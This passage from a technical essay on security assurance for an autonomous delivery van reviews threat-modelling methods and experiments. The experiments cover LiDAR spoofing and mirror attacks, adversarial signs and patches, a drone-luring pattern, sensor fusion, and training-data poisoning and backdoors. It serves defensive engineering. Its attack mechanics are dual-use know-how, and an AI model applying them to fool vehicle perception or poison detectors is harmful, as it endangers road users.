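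The standard's scope is a bigger problem for the delivery vehicle, because it excludes back-end servers, which carry most of the slow data flow. A carmaker could follow the standard conscientiously and never examine who labels the images. The NIST taxonomy covers poisoned data, but Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies. An attack that poisons the detector using a labeller's stolen password therefore starts outside the scope of both documents. ATLAS includes stolen credentials, which is a good reason to use it alongside them.

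The second edition of the standard will not close this gap. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The new edition would still exclude external systems from its scope but would refer to the standards that apply to them. Until it is published, the 2021 edition remains current. A separate draft, dated July 2026 in DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility.

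### Starting from the harm

STPA-Sec works in the opposite direction. William Young and Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it from STPA, a safety analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first name the losses they cannot accept, such as an injured pedestrian, and the system states that could lead to them. They then diagram which people and components control which others, and what feedback the controllers receive. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous for it to be missing, to come when it should not, to come too early or too late, or to stop too soon or go on too long. They look for causes last, and an attacker is one of several possible causes.

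If the command to brake is missing at a stop sign, the van enters the junction. If the command comes at full force when the road ahead is empty, the car behind may hit the van. A sticker, a poisoned detector, mud on the lens or a software fault could each cause the missing command. Engineers can require the van to slow down at known junctions without first deciding which of the four is most likely. STPA-Sec also easily covers the satellite receiver, because a false position disturbs the feedback to route planning even when no learned component has made an error.

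STPA-Sec does not rate how hard an attack would be. It also has no catalogue of machine-learning attacks, so someone still has to know that, for example, a clean-label backdoor is possible. I would not expect a team to manage with either STPA-Sec or STRIDE alone.

### Three paths through the delivery vehicle

For every credible path, the team chooses at least one of four outputs: a design requirement, an adversarial test, a monitor or a recorded assumption. If a credible path has none of these, the team has dropped it without recording the decision. The table shows one example path for each route of attack and assumes, for reasons given below, that the operator has added a radar and a map of known stop signs. The ratings are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own.

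| | False LiDAR returns | A deceptive sign | Poisoned fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Light that reaches the LiDAR from the street | The face of a real stop sign | Recordings or labels, before monthly training |
| What the attacker needs | Specialised equipment, knowledge of the sensor, line of sight to a moving van | A pattern that works on this detector or a similar one, and a few minutes at the sign | Influence over part of the training set and, for a backdoor, a trigger in the street later |
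| Harm | The van brakes hard for nothing and the car behind hits it | The van enters a junction without stopping | Every van with the new detector makes the attacker's chosen error |
| Feasibility and impact | Medium, major | High, severe | Medium, severe |
| Design requirement | Full braking needs agreement between two of three types of sensor | The van stops if either the camera or the map indicates a stop sign | Every recording and label has a traceable origin, and no place, van or labeller supplies more than a set share |
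| Adversarial test | Add false returns to sensor data in simulation, then repeat on a closed track with testers who know the braking rule | Attack printed signs on a closed track at many distances and angles, with full knowledge of the detector | Poison a copy of the training set, retrain, and measure both the chosen error and how often the checks catch it |
| Monitor | Number of LiDAR objects that no other sensor confirms | Junctions where camera and map disagree | Changes between versions on a protected set of recordings, and clusters of odd recordings from one place |
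| Recorded assumption | Nobody can fool LiDAR and radar at the same moment | The map is current and outsiders cannot alter it | The attacker cannot reach the protected recordings |

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* assigns the same risk level to a major impact with medium feasibility and a severe impact with low feasibility. The LiDAR path ranks below the other two on that scale. It is still not safe to ignore, but the ranking suggests spending the first week of testing on the other two paths.

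Each cell should lead to something a reviewer can check. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) shows one way to organise this, matching every activity in its method to a document that ISO/SAE 21434 requires. A threat scenario there has to name the target, the property the attacker compromises and the cause. "Poisoned data" would therefore have to be expanded to something like "a labeller at the contractor changes stop-sign labels, so the detector loses its integrity".

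### How the analysis changes the design

The original van detected obstacles with only a camera and a LiDAR. Suppose it brakes when at least k of its n sensors report an obstacle. An attacker has to fool k sensors to create a false obstacle or blind n − k + 1 to hide a real one, and these two numbers always add up to n + 1.

In a van with two sensors, the number an attacker must fool to trigger false braking and the number they must fool to prevent braking add up to three, so one of these attacks requires fooling only one sensor, whatever rule the engineers choose. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, false LiDAR returns are enough to stop the van. If both must agree, hiding an obstacle from the camera is enough to cause a collision. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree forces the attacker to fool two sensors for either attack, which replaces a single step in the attack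 tree with two steps that must both succeed.

The arithmetic holds only if one trick cannot fool two sensors at once, so the third sensor should use a different physical principle. Radar uses radio waves, so light aimed at the LiDAR does not affect it. A second LiDAR of the same model would add much less protection. Even three different sensors do not help against a solid decoy, such as a dummy in the road, because they all correctly measure a real object. An attacker can also wait for thick fog, when the camera may contribute nothing and leave the van with only two useful sensors.

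Radar and ordinary LiDAR readings are of little use for checking the printed face of a sign, so the engineers use a map as a second source of a different kind. If somebody puts stickers on a sign that is on the map, the van still stops. The map doesn't help with a sign too new to be on it, such as one the town put up last week. It is also a new target, because anyone who can delete an entry can remove the protection, so the engineers have to add the map to the drawing and go through the steps again. The map also makes false stops more likely, because a wrong entry is now enough to halt the van where there is no sign.

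In the slow flow, a signed record of which van made a recording, when, and who labelled it makes it harder to slip in files from outside. It also lets the operator withdraw everything one labeller touched and retrain. The record cannot show whether a scene was staged, because a genuine van will record odd objects that somebody has arranged on a pavement and sign the recording correctly. The cap on how much data any one place can supply addresses that case, but Dstl warns that a small amount of data is enough for a backdoor, so the engineers have to test the cap rather than assume that a low percentage is safe.

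### How good are threat models?

Researchers commonly judge a threat analysis by its precision (the share of reported threats that are correct), recall (the share of all correct threats that the analysts found) and productivity (the number of correct threats found per hour). Recall matters most for assurance but is also the hardest to trust, because it depends on a reference list of correct threats that experts have to write. If the experts missed an attack, recall does not fall when the analysts miss it too.

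Most of the evidence concerns STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues measured its precision, recall and productivity in an academic setting, and *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reports that their students were fairly precise but slow. Another controlled experiment compared applying STRIDE to each element with applying it to each interaction and, according to *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), found no statistically significant difference in precision, recall or productivity.

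In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison because earlier results had given practitioners little evidence for choosing a technique. Teams that examined interactions did better, but *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the differences in productivity and precision were again not significant. The differences may still be real but too small for the experiment to detect. Even so, this evidence gives a certifier no good reason to prefer a threat model merely because its developers used one variant.

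Studies of threat modelling in companies mostly measure how well it is adopted and whether staff find it useful. One followed five agile projects in a single firm and listed 21 challenges in adopting threat modelling, including a poor understanding of how to elicit threats. Another found that staff still considered threat analysis useful 30 and 120 days later. That is encouraging for managers who have to pay for it, but staff can find an analysis useful even if it missed an important attack.

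A team can estimate how many threats it has missed by having two groups analyse the delivery vehicle independently and comparing their lists. If the first group finds 12 valid threats, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the groups have found 16, so about four are probably missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

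The estimate assumes that the groups search independently. If both work from the same catalogue, they may share 9 threats instead of 6. The estimated total then falls to about 13, the number they have found together, so the analysis looks complete although the van is no safer. High agreement can therefore come from shared training. It would make sense to give the second group a different method, for instance STPA-Sec if the first used STRIDE, and to include somebody who has worked with LiDAR hardware.

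### Attacks that nobody imagined

A threat model covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. The feasibility rating F is the maximum over the known attack paths, so a newly discovered path can raise it but never lower it. If every step is rated correctly, an incomplete tree therefore gives a lower bound on how easy the attack is, and a low rating may result from a short search rather than a difficult attack.

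Catalogues reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) compared its own list of known attacks with ATLAS and found five that ATLAS lacked. One of them, adversarial fine-tuning, was also missing from the NIST taxonomy. ATLAS has grown since. Vassilev and colleagues say that their taxonomy is not exhaustive. They count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, which is more than a team developing a delivery van will read.

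Design-time threat modelling is usually defended on the grounds that a threat model also records its assumptions, which operators can monitor after release. Suppose engineers dismissed one form of LiDAR spoofing because they assumed attackers could not imitate the way the sensor varied its pulses, and researchers have since defeated one such scheme. If the assumption was recorded, the operator can find and suspend every claim that depended on it. Otherwise, nothing in the certification argument shows that the discovery undermines those claims.

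This works only if somebody is responsible for monitoring security news. ISO/SAE describe monitoring as a response to changing conditions such as new attack technologies, and call a criterion for deciding whether security news needs analysis a "trigger". A useful entry for the van might read: "If anyone publishes an attack that fools this LiDAR and a radar together, the braking claim lapses and the vans drive at 20 km/h until we have repeated the test." This entry sets out the event and the consequence before anyone is under pressure to keep the deliveries going.

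The defence is only partly convincing, because people cannot monitor an assumption they did not notice making. Monitoring for harm helps with some of these unnoticed assumptions. Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021), in *Odyssey*, argue that machine learning allows new kinds of attack whose consequences still fall into a few familiar categories. An alarm that goes off whenever a van crosses a known stop line at speed works regardless of how the attacker caused the crossing. But it goes off too late to prevent the first crossing, and if the cause is a poisoned detector, every other van running the same version may have the same fault.

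The threat model also needs a date for its next review. ATLAS changes monthly, the next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is years away, and the current edition is not explicit about how to update the results of a TARA. For the delivery vehicle, the natural time for a review is before each monthly release. Before version 15 goes out, the engineers can check whether the sensors, the labelling company or the data flows have changed and whether any trigger has fired, and hold the release back if what they find affects a claim.

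## Physical and simulated attacks on perception

The formula for overall risk needs an attack success rate, s, and ordinary recordings cannot supply it. An attack in the street has to get through three stages. It must change what a sensor records, the changed recording must make the detector err, and the error must lead the van to do something harmful. For any one attack,

s = P(recording changes) × P(detector errs, given the change) × P(van does harm, given the error).

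Few experiments follow an attack from the sensor recording through the detector to the vehicle's behavior. Researchers who aim lasers at a LiDAR on a test road measure whether they can change the recording and, usually, how the detector responds. Simulations start from a changed recording and count the detector's errors over thousands of scenes. Tests on commercial cars and drones cover the whole chain, but when an attack fails, they rarely show which stage stopped it. Some researchers count success per video frame and others per drive, and the two figures can differ greatly.

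### How false returns get into a LiDAR's measurements

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, give the formula by which a LiDAR converts the timing of its near-infrared pulses into distance. If c is the speed of light and Δt the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection, the distance is

d = cΔt / 2.

A reflection from 20 metres away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second, and a timing error of seven billionths of a second moves the measured point by a metre. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, typically ten times a second, and combines the results into a point cloud. The detector then searches the cloud for groups of points shaped like cars or people.

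In an injection attack, the attacker sends light that reaches the sensor at chosen moments, creating points where there is no object. Enough points in the right arrangement look like a wall or a vehicle. The attacker has to know where the sensor is pointing at each instant, so a manufacturer can defeat the usual laser version by randomly varying the timing of the pulses. A removal attack needs less precision. Strong pulses mask the real reflections, so the object's points disappear from their proper place and the detector misses the object.

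Several recent LiDARs also use pulse fingerprinting to authenticate their pulses. The sensor apparently sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and discards reflections with the wrong gap. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, point out that manufacturers introduced this to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and that security was a side benefit. More elaborate authentication would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and would leave less for measuring distant objects.

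### A pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h

Earlier researchers had attacked LiDARs on approaching vehicles only at vehicle speeds of 5 km/h or less. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light the LiDAR emits, follows it as the vehicle approaches and starts the attack from about 110 metres away. On a closed private road, a person drove the test vehicle towards a pedestrian at speeds of up to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. For safety, the pedestrian stood two metres outside the lane.

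The team's main result is a success rate of at least 96% in hiding the pedestrian down to 20 metres, roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h. They obtained it on a Livox Horizon, which is not among the LiDARs they list as having pulse authentication. In separate runs, they attacked the Hesai AT128, which does authenticate pulses, using a modified method that concentrates the attack pulses on the moments when the sensor faces the object.

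| Trial | LiDAR | Detector | Speed and driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Livox Horizon | Learned | 60 km/h, human | Hidden in 96% of frames at 20–30 m and 100% at 30–70 m |
| Hide a pedestrian despite pulse authentication | Hesai AT128 | Learned | 60 km/h, human | Hidden in 50% of frames at 20–30 m, 87% at 30–40 m and 100% at 40–70 m |
| Inject a wall | VLP-32c, with predictable timing | None reported | 60 km/h, human | About 1,000 false points on average at 20–30 m |
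| Hide a mock car | VLP-32c | Clustering rule | 5 km/h, driving software | The vehicle hit the mock car |
| Inject a wall | VLP-32c | Clustering rule | 15 km/h, driving software | The vehicle stopped until the attack ended |

With no attack, the AT128's detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of frames at 20 to 30 metres, so a 50% miss rate under attack is no worse than usual. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only pedestrians that the detector would otherwise have found, which gives an attack success rate of about zero at that range, about 75% at 30 to 40 metres and 100% at 40 to 50 metres. Pulse authentication therefore did not stop the attack at longer range, but the trial cannot show what happens near the braking distance. With no attack, the Horizon's detector found every pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres, so the 96% there is a real effect of the attack.

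The sample is also small. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds. If the LiDAR produced ten frames a second, four runs gave about 24 frames in each ten-metre band, and a single detection would account for the 96%. Where the attack succeeded in all 24 frames, the detector could still find the pedestrian in up to about 12% of frames under the 3/n rule, even if we generously assume that frames from one run are independent.

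The crashes came from a different set-up, in which Sato and colleagues let Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, control a small vehicle with an older LiDAR. The system found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, without a learned detector. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it under attack. The team kept to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site, and the road limited the injected-wall test to 15 km/h. These trials show that driving software can cause a collision when points are missing. No trial combined high speed, a learned detector and a vehicle driving itself, so the step from missing points to collision remains unmeasured at 60 km/h, though Sato and colleagues think a crash at that speed very likely.

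A delivery van in town drives more slowly, so it needs less distance to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so 20 metres at 60 km/h becomes about five at 30 km/h, plus four more if the software takes half a second to respond. The van can therefore still stop in time if it first detects a pedestrian ten metres away. In the Horizon trials at 30 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in 78% of frames between 10 and 20 metres. The vehicle would record about 12 frames over that distance, and if they were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all of them would be 0.78¹², or about 5%. Frames under attack are probably far from independent, and an object database may need several detections before it registers an object. Even so, the result at 60 km/h probably overstates the danger for a slow van.

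The roadside device cost about $2,300 in parts, and the team ran it with more than $11,000 of laboratory equipment. It assumes a flat, straight road and a known sensor height. These requirements put it somewhat beyond the resident in the van's threat model, who has €2,000.

### Mirrors in place of lasers

A mirror costs much less. Yahia and colleagues spent around $60 on flat glass mirrors and used them to redirect the LiDAR's own pulses. A mirror angled towards the sky or the ground can hide whatever stands behind it, because pulses that would have hit the object go elsewhere. It can also create an object. A pulse bounces off the mirror, hits something to the side and returns by the same path, but the sensor's formula assumes a straight line. The measured distance is

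d = (LiDAR to mirror) + (mirror to object),

and the point appears along the original direction, behind the mirror. With a mirror eight metres from the van and a wall four metres from the mirror, the van records a surface 12 metres ahead where the road may be clear.

Yahia and colleagues measured these effects outdoors with a commercial Ouster LiDAR, then placed mirrors in the path of a vehicle running Autoware. The false points passed through perception and planning and triggered emergency braking. They also added their geometric model to the CARLA driving simulator to repeat the attacks in traffic. The road tests are evidence that one driving system can brake in response to a reflection. The simulation covers more situations, but its results depend on how accurately the geometric model represents dirty, curved or badly aligned mirrors.

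The mirrors cast doubt on the delivery van's medium feasibility rating for false LiDAR returns. An attacker using a mirror needs no specialised equipment or knowledge of the sensor, but has to place the mirror well and leave it in public view. The engineers would have to consider raising the rating to high. Pulse authentication offers no obvious protection, because the reflected pulses come from the van itself. The engineers would also have to test whether a mirror disturbs the radar, because the braking rule assumes that nobody can fool both sensors at once.

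### Nine detectors on simulated attacks

Road tests are too slow for comparing many detectors. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark separate from MITRE's catalogue of the same name, instead simulates attacks on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset. Attacked and clean stretches alternate every 32 frames, or about three seconds. For injection attacks, the software creates a phantom car by copying the LiDAR points of a real car from another recording. It places them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle and removes any that a nearer object would block. The phantom either moves with the vehicle or stays in a fixed place. For removal attacks, the software deletes points in a sector around a real car, at rates that Sato and colleagues measured on the AT128.

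An injection succeeds if the detector draws a box whose overlap with the phantom's box is at least 70% of the volume the two cover together. A removal succeeds if no box overlaps the real car's box by that much.

The table shows five of the nine detectors. The clean score is Waymo's mean average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. The phantom column is for the hardest setting, with 500 to 1,000 injected points at a fixed place in the world.

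| Detector | Clean score | Phantoms detected | Cars hidden, 60° sector | Cars hidden, 20° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one frame | 65.7 | 32% | 77% | 100% |
| CenterPoint, four frames | 69.1 | 45% | 59% | 94% |
| LoGoNet, camera and LiDAR | 68.6 | 37% | 68% | 100% |
| MSF, eight frames | 74.4 | 54% | 54% | 99% |
| PTT, 32 frames | 74.9 | 50% | 50% | 99% |

MSF reported more than half of the phantoms, yet its average score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. The drop was small because one extra box has little effect on the score among all the real objects in a scene, and half the frames contained no attack. An engineer who watched only the average score would have missed the problem. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove it either, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of the phantom boxes confidence scores above 0.7.

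The detectors that did best on clean data tended to report more phantoms but miss fewer of the cars an attack tried to hide. Zhang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between robustness to phantoms and robustness to hiding (R² = 0.87), but it covers only nine detectors, some of which are versions of one another. The trade-off also depends partly on the simulation's settings. A simulated attack 60° wide deletes 90% of a car's points, and a better detector can recognise the car from the remaining 10%. An attack 20° wide deletes all the points, because the attacker's laser can concentrate its power, and every detector misses at least 94% of the cars.

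The definition of success may widen the gap further. It does not require that the detector found the car before the attack, so a weak detector's ordinary misses count as successful removals. It also counts a car as hidden when the detector still draws a box with 60% overlap, although such a box would make a van brake for a real car.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for why better detectors report more phantoms. One is that detectors that combine several frames carry false points forward from earlier frames. The two versions of CenterPoint fit this explanation, since the four-frame version reports 45% of phantoms and the other version reports 32%. The second explanation is a common training technique called ground-truth sampling, in which developers copy the points of labelled cars from some scenes and paste them into others to give the detector more examples. Pasted cars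 can appear where a real LiDAR could never have seen them, but they are always labelled "car". A detector that learns well from these examples will also draw a box around an injected car.

To separate the explanations, the team added a memory of where objects had been to PHiM, a detector that otherwise works on single frames. The memory came before the detection step, so the detector could compare new points with earlier scans. Adding it reduced removal successes in all six settings, but with injected points the detector reported more phantoms in five of the six, by between 0.6 and 5.7 percentage points. The team concluded that accumulated memory errors are an unlikely cause and that the training technique is the better explanation. This evidence is indirect because the experiment changed the memory but not the pasting. A more direct test would train two otherwise identical detectors, one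 with pasted cars and one without, and a van operator who retrains every month could run it.

Multi-frame detectors also recover quickly. With a 40° sector, the four-frame CenterPoint lost about 47% of targeted cars after one attacked frame and about 90% once all four frames were affected. When the newest frame was clean again, the loss fell to about 15%, although the other three frames were still corrupted. The output depends mostly on the newest frame, which limits how long an attack's effect lasts but also means a few seconds of clean history give little protection when the attack begins.

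Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated these rankings with a real laser. Their simulated attacker can reproduce a recorded car almost perfectly. In the 60 km/h trials, Sato and colleagues placed about 1,000 false points in front of a moving vehicle, but the points formed a wall rather than a car, and the sensor was an older one with predictable timing. The injection results therefore describe how detectors would respond to an attack that is harder to carry out on a LiDAR with randomised timing than the benchmark assumes. They are better suited to comparing versions 14 and 15 of the van's detector than to estimating how often an attacker in the street would succeed.

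### Altered stop signs and commercial cars

Most experiments with stickers on traffic signs have used detectors from academic work. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three such attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. Without access to the cars' software, they designed each pattern on two publicly available detectors and relied on it to work against the cars as well.

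Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave five functions to attack and 30 combinations of function, attack and substitute detector. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. Two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded every time, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the attacks' inventors had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic detectors.

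The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced a reliable success. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the inventors had not released their code. In the original set-ups, two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate. Inaccurate rebuilding is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

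However, zero successes in three drives rules out little, because an attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. The paper's estimate that its findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is based on each brand's total sales and assumes that one tested model represents the whole brand.

Wang and colleagues offer one possible reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remember signs. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and these three still responded as if the sign were there. For such a car, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the system could recognise it, whereas one who wants to create a false sign needs only a single success. As a simplified model, suppose there are m such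 moments and the attack works independently at each with probability q. Then

P(sign stays hidden) = qᵐ and P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With q = 0.9 and m = 10, the sign stays hidden on only 35% of drives. With q = 0.5, a hiding attack works on about one drive in a thousand, while a false-sign attack works on nearly all drives. When Wang and colleagues applied their own measures, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from an apparent 50 to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the detector.

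Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it was never fooled and the only car that was fooled has it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the substitutes may matter more, but the manufacturers' software is closed, so the experiment cannot settle the question. For the delivery van, sign memory would add protection against stickers but make a briefly displayed false sign more effective. The engineers already accept some false stops because either the camera or the map can halt the van, and they would have to count the additional false stops from sign memory as well.

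### A drone that comes too close

Attacks on commercial cars did far worse than their published scores suggested, but experiments on tracking drones had the opposite result. A tracking drone films a person and follows them at a constant distance by keeping the box that its tracker draws around them the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had walked away. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracker draw too small a box.

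The geometry is simple. A person's apparent height in the image is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance. If the pattern makes the tracker report only a fraction ρ of that height, a drone set to follow at distance d₀ settles where ρ/d = 1/d₀, that is, at

d = ρd₀.

When ρ is 0.45, a drone meant to keep 20 metres away ends up nine metres away, which is within reach of a net gun, according to the paper. The pattern is also designed to make the reported box shrink further as the drone approaches, so each error leads to a larger one.

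On recorded video, the attack did only moderately well, averaging 53.6% over four trackers, against 36.0% for an umbrella showing a plain photograph of the person. The score fell to 34.0% with a person and a place that the designers had not used. Patterns made for one tracker barely worked on another, scoring 4.0% on average, or 13.1% for an earlier design that looked roughly like a standing human. In flight, however, the attack succeeded every time against a drone that the team had built and whose tracker they knew completely. They also demonstrated captures or crashes with three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without access to their software.

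Part of the discrepancy comes from the scoring, which averages over strict thresholds for how far the box must shrink. More of it comes from the control loop, because the drone responds to every frame and a modest error that persists can pull it in steadily. A sign-recognition system with memory needs only one correct frame to defeat a hiding attack, but a drone that follows a box has no comparable way to cancel earlier errors. The commercial demonstrations prove that capture is possible on those models, but they are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user with an umbrella would succeed.

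The delivery van does not follow people, but it may keep its distance from the car ahead. If it estimated that distance from the size of the car's bounding box in the camera image, a pattern on the car's rear could have a similar effect. LiDAR or radar measures distance directly and would remove that weakness, provided the control software relies on that measurement.

### Patterns for viewers overhead

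Patches that hide cars from aerial detectors can perform very differently in digital images and in print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches against a detector they knew completely and tested them in digital images before printing them. In the images, strips around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence to about 14% of its normal level, compared with 27% for a patch on the roof. When the team filmed real cars from about 40 metres up, the roof patch worked better. It reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal, while the strips reduced it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. From a drone at about 60 metres, confidence with the roof patch ranged from 21% of normal in shade to 75% in one of the sunny tests.

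A control experiment with random patches complicates the digital results. Without any patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20, and the optimised one lowered it to 6, so the random pattern alone produced 36 of the 50 points lost. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Its confidence measure supports this better, falling by 29% with the random roof patch and 73% with the optimised one. An assessor would want to know which measure predicts whether the detector still finds the car.

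Studies of physical attacks use "real-world" to describe a wide range of tests. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes camouflage clothing against drones, says that most studies use only flat images. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests its patterns on image collections with four generations of one detector family, and notes that many earlier designs used colours that are hard to produce with real pigments. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports real-world tests on 1:24-scale model cars, at which size a five-metre car is about 21 centimetres long. Tests on model cars include the effects of printing and a real camera, but they cannot reproduce haze, vibration or the small number of pixels that a full-sized car fills when seen from high above.

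### What sensor fusion changed

Combining sensors is the obvious defence against an attack on one of them, but the results depend on where their data are combined. LoGoNet, in the ATLAS benchmark, merges camera and LiDAR data inside a single learned detector. The simulated attacks altered only the LiDAR data, so the camera images still showed an empty road where a phantom had been added and a car where LiDAR points had been removed. LoGoNet still reported 37% of phantoms in the hardest setting, compared with 32% to 37% for the single-frame LiDAR-only detectors. It missed slightly fewer cars than they did at 60°, but missed every car at 20°. Training had apparently given the LiDAR data so much weight that contrary camera evidence made little difference.

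Explicitly comparing separate sensors can expose an object that is hidden from one of them. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) examines uncrewed boats disguised with printed hull patterns. When the attacker had full knowledge of the camera's detector, the patterns hid 6 of 33 boats from one detector and 8 of 35 from another. These samples are small, and the true rate behind 6 in 33 could be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. Against a detector that the attacker had not used to design the patterns, they hid between 5% and 8% of boats. A hidden boat still leaves a radar track, which the assumed check would flag because it has no matching camera detection.

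The flag does not identify which sensor is wrong. Spray, glare and fog also produce radar tracks without camera matches, and in the boat experiments glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. Treating every mismatch as an attack will cause many false alarms, but a system that ignores mismatches in bad weather is open to attack at those times. The check also cannot catch a boat that the camera detects but labels as harmless, although none of the patterns caused this error.

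Sato and colleagues regard sensor fusion as helpful but far from sufficient. Their device follows one LiDAR, but they see no great technical difficulty in running several at once. Extra LiDARs on the same vehicle may add little protection, because manufacturers avoid overlapping their fields of view to prevent interference. Other researchers have found attacks on cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors. None of these experiments measured how much harder it is to make two such attacks work at once on a moving vehicle.

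If the delivery van's combined camera and LiDAR detector behaves like LoGoNet, its output depends mostly on LiDAR. Counting that output as two votes in the van's two-out-of-three braking rule would allow false LiDAR returns alone to trigger full braking. The rule therefore needs a separate detector for each sensor, with agreement checked afterwards, and the engineers have to test it by corrupting one sensor at a time.

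### From published attacks to the van's own success rate

In an assurance case, one convincing success is enough to disprove a claim that an attack is impossible. After the AT128 trials, no certification argument can rest on the claim that pulse authentication prevents removal attacks. The 28 failed combinations on commercial cars give the van's operator almost no support, because the van has a different detector and its attacker may try a different pattern.

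The engineers also cannot take a rate for each stage from a different paper and multiply them. The 96% applies to one LiDAR and its detector, the collision to another LiDAR with a clustering rule, and the later probabilities depend on exactly how the earlier stage changed the recording. The team can use simulation to find the worst scenes and angles for version 14 and choose what to try on the track, but they have to measure the attack success rate by attacking the van itself.

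Suppose the team stages 30 attacks of one kind on a closed track, with testers who know the braking rule, and the van behaves safely every time. By the 3/n rule, that attack's success rate is below about 10% at 95% confidence, if the runs are independent and represent what an attacker would do. With the attack share and natural failure rate from the earlier example, attacks could still contribute up to ten times the natural risk. Lowering that limit to the natural risk would take about 300 runs, all of them safe. Repeating them for a new detector every month would be expensive, and an adaptive attacker can spend the same month looking for an attack the team did not stage.

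## Experiments with manipulated training data

Unlike false LiDAR returns and stickers, an attacker's influence on the month's training recordings changes the detector itself. The operator then sends the changed version to every van in the fleet.

### How altered examples become behaviour

If several training examples with different labels look alike to the network, the usual loss for classifiers is smallest when the network's confidence in each label matches that label's share of those examples. The network then predicts the most common label, so an attacker needs a majority only among the examples that resemble the target input.

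Suppose a training set contains 10,000 images of stop signs, 200 of which show signs half covered in snow, and an attacker can relabel 150 images as speed-limit signs. If the attacker picks the images at random, 98.5% of the labels are still right and the detector still recognizes stop signs. If all 150 images show snow, three-quarters of the snowy signs have the wrong label, and the detector learns a bias toward misreading stop signs in snow. Lowering overall accuracy takes far more data, and *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that attacks that aim to do this typically need broader access than targeted ones.

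To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a yellow sticker to the 150 images and mislabels them as speed-limit signs. Because the sticker appears only in these images, the detector can reduce its loss by associating the sticker with speed-limit signs, without getting any ordinary image wrong.

Clean-label poisoning achieves a similar result with correct labels. The attacker puts the trigger on objects that belong to the chosen class, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. When the same trigger later appears on an object from another class, the network is more likely to predict the chosen class.

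Researchers have to find out by experiment how much poisoned data an attack needs, because a real network does more than count labels. It may miss a small sticker, or apply what it learned about snow to fog.

### Why a held-out test passes the model

Research on backdoors in neural networks largely began with *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, added copies of stop signs with a trigger the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They trained a traffic-sign detector this way for each of three triggers and compared the results with a detector trained on the unaltered images.

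| Detector | Accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Engineers usually test a detector on images held out from training. If none of those images contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive during the test, and adding more such images would not help. A breakdown by class might have raised suspicion about the detector with the bomb trigger, whose accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 points below that of the detector trained on clean data. The other two backdoored detectors lost less accuracy on those signs, and an engineer could easily attribute their losses to chance.

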